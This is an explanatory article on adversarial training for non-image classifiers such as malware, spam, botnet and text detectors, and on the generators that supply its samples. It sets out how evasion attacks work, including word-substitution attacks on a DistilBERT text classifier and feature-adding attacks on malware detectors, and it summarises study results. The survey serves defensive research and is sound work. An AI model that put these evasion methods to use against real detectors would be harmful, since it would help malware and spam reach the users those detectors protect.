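# Adversarial training against evasion attacks on non-image classifiers, and the generators that supply its samples

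## Evasion attacks and how adversarial training answers them

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as malicious and harmless files, or spam and legitimate mail. In an *evasion attack*, someone changes an input at the time of use so that the classifier mislabels it, without changing the training data. Adversarial training produces such inputs during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Most of its theory comes from image recognition, but many classifiers with real adversaries process other inputs, such as programs, network traffic, loan applications and messages.

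An *adversarial sample* (also called an "adversarial example") is an input that someone has changed to get it misclassified, while its true label stays the same. A *generator* is any procedure that produces adversarial samples, such as a gradient calculation or a search. A *trained generator* is one that is itself a learned model, such as a language model.

### Scores, thresholds and two examples

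Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A simple spam filter, for example, gives each word a weight, positive if the word appears mainly in spam and negative if it appears mainly in legitimate mail. It adds the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier wrongly flags. The usual measure in security work is the *detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate*, the share of malicious inputs the classifier catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a given share of legitimate ones, such as 0.1%.

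*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that developers of malware classifiers often set the threshold conservatively because harmless files are so common. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a scanner that sees a million harmless files and a thousand malicious ones in a day will raise 5,000 false alarms, or five for every malicious file. A conservative threshold reduces false alarms, but it also means that a malicious file needs less modification to evade detection.

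Small changes to a spam message can be enough to evade a filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on messages labelled by Hotmail users, then counted how many innocuous words a spammer would have to add to get a message through. Adding thirty well-chosen words got half of the previously blocked spam past either filter. They had set the false-positive rate at 10%, which is high for real mail, but the filters were more vulnerable in a brief test at 5%.

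In the malware example, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Deleting content from a PDF tends to break it, while adding content is easy, so they allowed only additions. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a linear classifier almost always missed the malicious files once they had added 5 to 10 keywords. It failed for the same reason as the spam filters. In a linear model, a given feature changes the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains, so an attacker can keep adding the features with the most favourable weights.

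Attackers who know more about the classifier do better, though the difference is smaller than defenders might hope. A *white-box* attacker knows the classifier's internals, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to send test messages to the filter to find the thirty words. A spammer with no feedback, guessing from public collections of text, needed up to 150 words with the best word list. Biggio and colleagues' weaker attacker could not see the PDF classifier's internals and had only 100 files with the labels the classifier assigned to them. The attacker used these to train a substitute classifier, and attacks built on the substitute fooled the original nearly as often as white-box attacks did. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) is among the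 papers that add a grey-box attacker, who might know the list of features but not the trained model.

Adversarial training addresses evasion, in which the attacker looks for a way past a filter without changing it. It does not address *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data and so changes the filter for everybody. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated poisoning by sending the SpamBayes filter messages stuffed with ordinary vocabulary. The filter learned from them as spam and began to treat ordinary words as suspicious. Control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make it useless.

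### From spam filters to images

Training a classifier with its adversary in mind is older than the deep networks people now associate with it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, who gains if the message gets through, so the spammer makes the lowest-cost set of changes that works, provided the cost is less than the gain. The filter's designer can therefore work out which original messages a spammer might have changed into each incoming one, and include their probabilities when classifying it.

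The test used a collection with 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of them when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to twenty words. In later terminology, the *attack success rate* was 100%, meaning that every message the filter had detected before the attack escaped afterwards. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the same altered messages.

That near-complete recovery depended on the generous assumption that each side knew the other's costs and that the designer knew exactly how the spammer would choose. When the two sides kept playing, the game never stabilized. Words that the spammer added became suspicious, so he dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to using them.

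In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. They proved that, for linear classifiers, an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the labels can still find an evasive input nearly as good for the attacker as the best possible one, with a manageable number of queries. Biggio and colleagues then extended evasion to non-linear models. Their attack follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes lower the classifier's score fastest, and stops at a set distance from the original file. One of the remedies they suggested was adding the generated attack samples to the training set, which they expected to cause some false positives.

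Adversarial training took its present form in work on images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a generator that needs little enough compute to run inside the training loop. It computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 89.4% of these adversarial images before adversarial training and 17.9% after. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images. Random changes mostly cancel out, so adding variety to the training data does little unless the added samples increase the classifier's error.

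The 17.9% measures resistance only to the single-step generator that supplied the training samples, and a stronger attacker would take more steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained against a many-step generator and stated what the training was meant to achieve.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for classifier parameters that make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

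$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution and $\theta$ the classifier's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the true label. The *perturbation set* $\Delta(x)$ contains all the changed versions of $x$ that the attacker is assumed able to produce. Mądry and colleagues write the change as an amount added to the image, drawn from a fixed set. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the $\Delta(x)$ notation for Android malware, and it also fits objects for which the possible changes differ from one object to the next.

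The inner step of the formula, the maximum, holds the classifier fixed and searches the perturbation set for the version of $x$ on which the classifier does worst. This search is an evasion attack, and the generator carries it out. The outer step, the minimum, then holds those versions fixed and adjusts the parameters so that the classifier labels them correctly. The label $y$ stays the same throughout because disguising malware doesn't make it benign.

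Suppose a toy spam filter blocks messages that score above zero, and a spam message scores 4. The spammer may add three words. The words with the most negative weights have weights of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, so the inner step picks the first three, which lowers the score to −0.5 and lets the message through. The outer step then trains the filter on the altered message, labelled as spam. This moves the weights of the three added words towards zero and increases the weights of words that the spammer cannot do without. After a few such adjustments, a different set of three words lowers the score most, so the inner step has to run again against the updated filter.

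For a linear model in which the attacker may shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the worst change can be calculated without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it moves the score by exactly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training amounts to requiring the classifier to be right by at least that margin. For deep networks there is no such formula, so the inner step must approximate the worst change, and how useful the training is depends on the quality of that approximation. A small loss for every member of the perturbation set means that no allowed change fools the classifier on the data in question, but a small loss on the generator's samples proves little if the generator failed to find the bad cases.

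Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that the approximation is good for images, whose pixels a search can adjust smoothly. They restarted their multi-step search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the searches ended at nearly the same loss every time. Their hardened network correctly labelled more than 89% of attacked handwritten digits and 46% of attacked images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attack than to classify untouched images.

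The objective as it stands takes no separate account of *clean performance*, meaning how well the classifier does on inputs nobody has tampered with. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a version that does:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x', y)$$

The first term is the loss on the original input, and the second is the loss on its adversarial version $x'$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary training, and with $\alpha = 0$ the classifier trains only on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, were satisfied with the result, and did not tune it further. Security applications can also protect performance on benign inputs by leaving them unperturbed. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that only malicious inputs have an adversary behind them, since nobody disguises a legitimate email as spam. The perturbation set of a benign input then contains only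 that input, and the inner step runs only on the malicious data.

### Training, retraining and fine-tuning

Three procedures have similar names. In *adversarial training* proper, the generator runs throughout training and produces new adversarial samples for each batch, aimed at the current version of the classifier. In *adversarial retraining*, the defender generates samples once, or in separate rounds, adds them to the data and trains again. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, describe retraining as the simpler of the two. *Adversarial fine-tuning* continues training an already trained classifier on adversarial samples, usually mixed with clean ones. Any of these procedures produces a *hardened classifier*.

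Retraining suits generators that are too slow to run for every batch, as many that work on real programs are. Its weakness is that the samples exploit the old classifier, and the retrained one may have other gaps. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining help. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used such rounds on a model of the kind used in a commercial antivirus product, and the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% within several rounds. This result holds for the particular list of changes they gave the attacker.

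### Why the image methods do not carry over directly

An image classifier reads pixels, so changing the values it reads directly produces a new picture that anyone can save and send. Other classifiers read numbers or symbols (the *feature space*) that describe real programs, traffic, documents and messages (the *problem space*). The gap between these two spaces causes several difficulties.

Many features are discrete. An Android app either requests a permission or does not, so a gradient step that raises the feature from 0 to 0.3 produces a value that no app can have. A generator can round to a nearby legal value, but the rounded point may no longer fool the classifier. Features also depend on one another. Li and colleagues used features that record short sequences of operating system calls. Inserting one call changes several of these features at once, so the generator cannot choose them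 separately.

A modified program must still work. Adding a feature means adding the code that produces it, and removing one may remove the function for which the attacker wrote the program. But the modified program doesn't have to resemble the original. The image literature keeps changes small so that people won't notice them, whereas an attacker can add a great deal of harmless code to a program as long as it still runs. Mądry and colleagues used a small box of allowed pixel values around each image as their perturbation set. A similar box around a program's features would include changes that no program can undergo and exclude large ones that an attacker would be willing to make.

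Even when a feature vector looks valid, an attacker may be unable to build a program that produces it. Feature extraction discards information, and in general no procedure reverses it; researchers call this the inverse mapping problem. Its severity depends on the features. Biggio and colleagues could invert their keyword counts by adding keywords to the file, but they warned that features built from overlapping sequences would not allow this. The antivirus model of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues takes as input reports of what a program did when run in a sealed environment, which adds another step between the program and the feature vector.

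An adversarial sample that corresponds to a real, working object is a *realisable sample*, and researchers have set out four conditions for attacks that produce them. Bostani and colleagues found that training on realisable samples was crucial for maintaining a malware classifier's clean performance, especially for linear models. A plausible explanation is that a model with little flexibility loses some clean performance for every region it has to defend, so defending regions that no program can reach lowers performance with no benefit.

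### How it became the standard defence

Adversarial training is slow and, as the 46% on CIFAR10 shows, its protection is far from complete. It became the standard defence mainly because other defences failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step through which no gradient passes or by randomising the input. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, and the classifiers looked robust even though the vulnerable inputs still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other in part, using attacks that approximated the missing gradient or averaged over the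 randomness.

Biggio and colleagues had run into the same problem five years earlier. Their neural networks' score was nearly flat over large regions, which left the attack without a direction to follow and at first made the networks seem much more robust than their other PDF classifiers. The attack worked once they added a term that pulled it towards known legitimate files.

The two defences in the 2018 study that did not depend on this effect were both forms of adversarial training. On CIFAR10, with the same allowed change, the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, while four of the broken defences, each used alone, kept between 0% and 9%. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that others had found the method hard to apply to large image collections, and that training against one measure of change gives only limited protection under another.

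Later work has largely left this picture unchanged. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020, all failed against attacks adapted to them. It describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, with familiar drawbacks: it scales poorly with model size, does not transfer to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) likewise describes it as the most robust of the defences supported by experiment rather than by a mathematical guarantee.

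For malware, McFadden and colleagues call adversarial training "one of the few defenses" with a consistent record in tests. In their experiments on Android detectors, it gave less protection as the attacker became able to make more changes that the defender had not included in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that training a classifier against the wrong changes can make it more vulnerable to the changes attackers actually make. In both cases, protection depends heavily on $\Delta(x)$, the one term in the objective that the defender has to specify before training starts.

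## Listing the changes an attacker can make

A defender can specify the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$ at three levels of detail. The loosest allows *free feature changes*, meaning the attacker may alter any number the classifier reads as long as the total change stays within a limit $\epsilon$.

$$\Delta(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon\}$$

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, such as the number of features that differ. This set is the usual one for images, and standard software libraries include generators for it.

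Real inputs also follow rules that a distance limit does not cover. *Constrained feature changes* must satisfy both the limit and those rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) uses four types of rule for tabular data: which features the attacker can alter, the minimum and maximum value of each feature, its data type (continuous, integer or categorical), and how features relate to one another.

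The strictest level describes *changes to the object* itself. Let $z$ be the program or message, $\varphi$ the procedure that extracts its features, and $T$ a sequence of edits:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\varphi(T(z)) : T \text{ is available to the attacker and } T(z) \text{ is valid}\}$$

Every member of this set comes from a real object, so the inverse mapping problem does not arise, but someone has to build the edits, apply them and check that the results still work.

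### When a changed object is valid

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the four conditions that most later work on malware uses. *Available transformations* are the edits an attacker can carry out automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add code but not remove it. *Preserved semantics* means that the object still does what it did before. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition by a set of tests that both versions must pass, which makes it only as strict as those tests.

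*Plausibility* means that a person inspecting the object would take it for a normal one. This is hard to check automatically, so researchers either ask people or build the changes from pieces of genuine objects. *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives any automatic cleaning before the classifier. One early attack on Android detectors added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it uses. A tool that detects unused permissions can undo such a change, so a defender who runs one in production can leave those changes off the list.

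Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker did not set out to change. For example, an attacker who adds a call to a system function must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. An attacker aiming for the feature vector $x + \delta$ therefore ends up with a program at $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ holds what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These can raise or lower the score, and for software, calculating them in advance for every program is infeasible.

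Rules about features are therefore looser than rules about objects. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack requires an evasive feature vector within the rules, but that such a vector doesn't guarantee a real attack. A classifier that withstood every feature vector the rules allow would also withstand every real attack they cover, but if it fails on one of those vectors, attackers may have no way to exploit the failure.

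### Specifications for four kinds of input

For an Android app, a common specification lets the attacker add features but not remove them. If each feature is 1 when a component is present and 0 when it is absent, the modified app must satisfy $x'_i \ge x_i$ for every feature $i$. An app with features (1, 0, 1) may become (1, 1, 1) but not (0, 0, 1). Additions alone still give the attacker many options. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that adding useless content can alter almost any feature that a detector reads from a program without running it.

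Other representations need more detailed rules. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues set rules for the 13 categories of entry in their behaviour reports, such as files written and commands executed. Their attacker may add entries in any category but may not remove any. It may also replace entries in every category except system functions, where a replacement might break the program. If the attacker renames a file, the new name has to appear everywhere the report mentions that file, because otherwise the report would describe a program that could not have run.

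Network traffic features must also satisfy arithmetic rules. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) uses botnet data (traffic from infected computers under an attacker's control) in which total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Suppose a record shows 20 connections of 500 bytes each, or 10,000 bytes in total. A generator that raises the total to 15,000 must also raise the connections to 30, or the bytes per connection to 750, or change both. The simplest way to enforce the rule is to let the generator change two of the three features and calculate the third. A full specification has many more rules, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists 360 constraints for one set of network data.

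A loan record combines fixed fields with formulas. For records from the Lending Club, an American lender, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) lists 19 features that the attacker cannot change, 94 bounds and 10 relations between features. One relation gives the instalment $I$ in terms of the loan amount $L$, the interest rate per period $R$ and the number of periods $T$:

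$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. If the generator changes the term to 60 months, it must also lower the instalment to about 222. Another relation is that the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. Simonetto and colleagues turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the violation. For the account rule, the penalty is $\max(0, \text{open} - \text{total})$, so a record with 8 open accounts and 5 accounts in total has a penalty of 3. A generator can try to reduce this penalty while it tries to fool the classifier.

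In the loan-data tests in *A Unified Framework*, an older attack designed without such rules changed the decision on 11.9% of records, but none of its samples satisfied both the rules and the size limit. A search that accounted for the rules succeeded on 41.5%.

Someone first has to identify the rules that limit an attacker's changes. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* takes each feature's bounds from its minimum and maximum in the training data, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes a way to learn whole constraints from data when nobody has written them down. Either method can produce a rule that past applicants happened to follow but future ones could break.

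An attacker who changes a sentence must keep its meaning, but no formula defines this rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues use four requirements from earlier work on text: the meaning stays the same, no new grammatical errors appear, the characters largely overlap with the original, and nothing looks out of place. Generators approximate these requirements by replacing words with synonyms. The approximation can be rough. TextFooler, for example, turns "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy".

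In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested how often reviews keep their meaning after word-replacement attacks. They showed 378 people original reviews and versions altered by nine such attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals as positive or negative, compared with 71.9% of the altered texts. They also recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. They labelled TextFooler's texts correctly 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than the originals, but the figure was 55.4%, close to guessing, for two attacks that use a language model to choose replacements. If an attack flips a review's meaning, the altered text enters the training data with the wrong label.

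### Whether training samples must be realisable

Specifications this detailed take expert time, and the generators that respect them are slow. In their hardening study, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether samples from a looser perturbation set, which are easier to generate, protect just as well. The study covered three tasks and seven datasets. For each task, they chose as the threat a *realistic* attack, one whose samples are realisable. They then hardened one copy of the classifier on samples from that attack and other copies on the same number of samples from unrealistic attacks.

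The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms. The unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which swaps characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". An ordinary proofreading tool eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful samples and 7.3% of TextFooler's.

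For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes one feature and then recalculates the features related to it. The unrealistic attack was PGD, the multi-step gradient generator from the image literature, and none of its samples satisfied the traffic rules. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits the program file and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and a search called MoEvA2, with and without constraints on the features.

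Realistic samples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as the fastest unrealistic ones. For text the difference was small, 0.57 to 0.7 seconds against 0.15. FENCE took 0.95 seconds, against 0.12 for PGD. AIMED took 45 seconds per program, against 0.002 for PGD. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds, so meeting feature constraints alone can take nearly as long as working on real programs.

The table gives each classifier's *robust accuracy*, the percentage of the realistic attack's samples that it labels correctly.

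| Task and attack | Dataset | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic samples | Hardened on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, TextFooler | Rotten Tomatoes | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Text, TextFooler | Tweet Offensive | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Text, TextFooler | AG News | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet, FENCE | Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, FENCE | Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, FENCE | Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
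| Malware, AIMED | Windows programs | 76.3 | 75.4 to 76.8 | 95.2 |

Unrealistic samples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and none for malware. Text classifiers trained on unrealistic DeepWordBug samples for 20 passes through the data still did not match those trained on TextFooler samples for 5. Increasing the number of unrealistic malware samples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not improve protection.

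The botnet result is strongest on Neris, where the classifier was initially good but had no resistance to FENCE. Perfect robustness means less on Rbot, because the classifier was poor even on untouched traffic, with an area under the curve of 63.5, where guessing scores 50. Even realistic training can achieve little on text, where the hardened film-review classifier still mislabelled more than four in five of TextFooler's samples.

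### Testing the explanation by direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an input. They compare direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measure size by "aggressiveness", which is the distance the attack moves the input divided by the distance from the input to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. They conclude that unrealistic samples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change.

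The direction and size of the changes distinguish malware from the other domains. The similarity between AIMED's changes and those of the unrealistic attacks was only 0.39, and AIMED's average aggressiveness was 42, compared with about 0.02 for the unrealistic attacks. But the same measures do not separate text from botnet traffic. Similarity was 0.89 and 0.92 on the two text datasets analysed, and between 0.88 and 0.97 on the botnet data. The text attacks were almost equally aggressive, while on Neris and Virut FENCE was about four times as aggressive as PGD. The botnet classifiers became fully robust and the text classifiers did not, although the text classifiers should have been better protected, judging by these numbers.

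The features each attack changes fit the results better. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent through one port. In the malware task, MoEvA2 changed only features that count byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many that record which system functions a program imports. For text, TextFooler's samples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews. In each case, protection depended on whether the training samples reached the regions where the real attack operates.

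This explanation still came after the results, and the three tasks it draws on also differed in other ways. The botnet classifiers were neural networks that trained against fresh samples throughout. The malware classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which the researchers retrained on a fixed batch. They computed its PGD samples on a separate neural network, so part of that failure may be due to a generator poorly matched to the forest.

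### Evidence that realism is not enough

Later work on Android malware found cases where unrealistic samples protected better than realistic ones. Bostani and colleagues adversarially trained a neural network that reads a large, sparse set of app features. They tested it against two realistic attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box PK-Greedy and the black-box EvadeDroid. Training on PK-Greedy samples gave 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but 0.5% against EvadeDroid. Training on samples from JSMA, an unrealistic generator, gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.6% against EvadeDroid.

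The order reversed with a smaller, denser set of features. Training on EvadeDroid's samples gave 94.3% against PK-Greedy and 85.5% against EvadeDroid, while training on JSMA's gave about 60% and 66%. Bostani and colleagues also found more robustness when the generator and the attacker altered the same features, which supports the coverage explanation.

The effect of training on unrealistic samples on clean performance depended on the model. The neural network's performance on clean apps barely dropped. For a linear classifier on the dense features, training on PGD samples lowered the clean F1 score from 71.3 to 51.8, while training on PK-Greedy's realisable samples lowered it to 70.9. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Bostani and colleagues also cite work on detectors that read raw program files, where training on unrealistic samples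 gave reasonable protection but significantly degraded clean performance.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of retraining detectors of malicious PDF files. Its main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file and keeps only versions that still behave maliciously. For two detectors that read a PDF's internal structure, retraining on EvadeML's samples increased the share of files that the attack failed to disguise, out of 100 malicious files, to 96% and 98%. Retraining on samples made by changing features freely resulted in 62% and 70%.

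They then identified *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. One detector had 8 among its roughly 6,000 features, and the other had 7 among 961. Preventing the feature-space generator from changing them raised its results to 87% and 100%, which closed most of the gap for the first detector and all of it for the second.

Tong and colleagues next tried other attacks on the same classifiers. Against a generator that only adds features, the classifiers hardened on EvadeML mostly fell to 0%, while those hardened on feature changes with the conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. EvadeML could also insert content, but its samples had covered only some of the ways to use the changes available to it. Realisable samples are worth training on, but they protect only the region they cover, and a looser set with a few well-chosen rules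 can cover more.

### All feasible changes, and only those

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defender should train on all the changes attackers can make to real objects and on no others. They think adversarial training biases a classifier towards the particular changes in its training samples rather than making it robust in general. Samples that no program can produce therefore bias the classifier towards regions no attacker can reach. If feasible changes are missing from training, an attacker can use them to reach regions the classifier has not learned.

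Their experiment supports this. Training on feasible changes cut the attack success rate to about 0%, while gradient-based adversarial training barely helped. When attackers could make up to 1,000 changes per report, about the number of entries in an average report, they succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original malware detector and 72.2% of the time after gradient-based training. The comparison favours their method, though, because the test attacker chose from the same list of changes as the generator that supplied the training samples.

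An attacker needs a real program, but defenders can train without building working malware. The classifier takes only features as input, so the training features only have to match what some feasible edit would produce. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that making and running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment, while editing the reports directly took 45 hours. The saving depends on the editing rules being right, and the researchers checked these by hand on only a few real runs.

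Restricting a generator to feasible changes can also leave a defender short of samples. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a malicious program may have no working variant that evades a given detector, in which case no generator can find one. The detector then already withstands every listed change to that program, but a defender who relies on such variants to enlarge a small malware collection will get none from it.

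The more serious weakness is that the list may not include all the changes an attacker can make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove a result linking the classifier's robustness to the success rate of the best possible attacker, but only for an attacker limited to the listed changes. Their list omits removal because it would require rewriting the source code, which they place outside the scope of their study. Yet the adversaries they name include malware writers, who have the source code.

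Even a well-founded rule can fail because of the software around the classifier. Tong and colleagues built an attack that used a flaw in one detector's feature extraction to hide the supposedly conserved features. A classifier that relied on those features alone detected none of the attacks, while one that had used them only to limit its training samples, and still took all the other features as input, resisted 98%.

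A defender may not know whether attackers can make a particular change. Listing a change that attackers can't make may lower the classifier's performance on clean data, but the defender can measure that before release. If the defender leaves out a change that attackers can make, no test built from the same list will find the gap. The list can also become incomplete later, as attackers become able to make new kinds of change.

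## Finding adversarial samples with gradients and search

After a defender specifies the perturbation set, a generator searches it for samples that the classifier gets wrong. The oldest generators start from one program or record and change it step by step. They need no training, but they must run a new search for every sample.

### Gradient steps on continuous features

For features that vary smoothly, the usual generator is PGD, short for projected gradient descent, which repeats one update:

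$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss grows as each feature increases. The generator keeps only the sign, so every feature moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest point in the perturbation set. Suppose a feature starts at 0.40, may change by at most 0.10, and moves in steps of 0.04. If the loss keeps growing with the feature, the feature moves to 0.44, 0.48, and then 0.52, which the projection reduces to 0.50.

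### Rounding and bit flipping for binary features

A feature that can only be 0 or 1 can't be changed in small steps. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, compared four ways around this problem. They described each Windows program by 22,761 features, each recording whether the program uses a particular system function, and let the attacker add functions but not remove them. A program that lacks 20,000 of the functions has $2^{20{,}000}$ possible versions, so no generator can try them all.

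Two of their generators take ordinary gradient steps through the values between 0 and 1 and round only at the end:

$$\bar{x}_j = \mathbf{1}\{x_j^k > \tau_j\} \lor x_j$$

Here $x_j^k$ is the value of feature $j$ after $k$ steps and $\tau_j$ is the rounding threshold. The "or" ($\lor$) acts as an add-only mask, so a feature the program already had stays at 1 whatever the rounding gives. dFGSM uses one fixed threshold, such as 0.5, while its variant rFGSM draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. If a feature ends at 0.2, dFGSM with a threshold of 0.5 never adds it, but rFGSM adds it one time in five. rFGSM can therefore produce a different sample from the same program each time it comes up in training.

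The other two generators flip bits directly. At each step, BGA (bit gradient ascent) adds every absent feature whose partial derivative is at least the length of the gradient divided by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of features. If a sample has four features, all absent, with derivatives of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the gradient's length is about 3.46 and the cut-off is about 1.73, so BGA adds only the first. BCA (bit coordinate ascent) adds only the absent feature with the largest derivative at each step. Both recalculate the gradient after each step and return the version with the highest loss among those they visited.

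*Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier attack on Android malware detectors that also adds one feature at a time. At each step, the generator adds the absent feature that would most increase the network's "benign" output. It stops when the detector classifies the app as benign or after 20 additions. It uses only entries in the app's manifest, which an attacker can add without changing the code.

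Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one network with each generator. In every batch, the generator replaced the malicious programs with versions altered to evade the current network and left the benign programs unchanged. The table shows the percentage of malicious test programs that each network missed, including those it would have missed unaltered. "Variety" is the number of distinct malicious feature vectors the network saw in training, divided by the number in ordinary training.

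| Trained on samples from | Variety | Unaltered | dFGSM attack | rFGSM attack | BGA attack | BCA attack | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 3.5 | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 1.0 | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
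| Grosse | 1.6 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Each network resisted the attack it was trained against, so all five would have passed a test that used only that attack. Only the network trained on rFGSM samples also resisted the other attacks reasonably well. The network trained on BCA samples, which added almost no variety, missed nearly all the samples from three of the other attacks.

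Al-Dujaili and colleagues conclude that training on more varied samples makes a network more robust, and they suggest tracking variety during training as an early indicator of robustness. The relationship is not exact, since the Grosse samples were less varied than dFGSM's but produced a network that did better in its worst case, and the comparison covered only five networks. They also acknowledge that their measure of variety ignores where the samples lie relative to benign programs.

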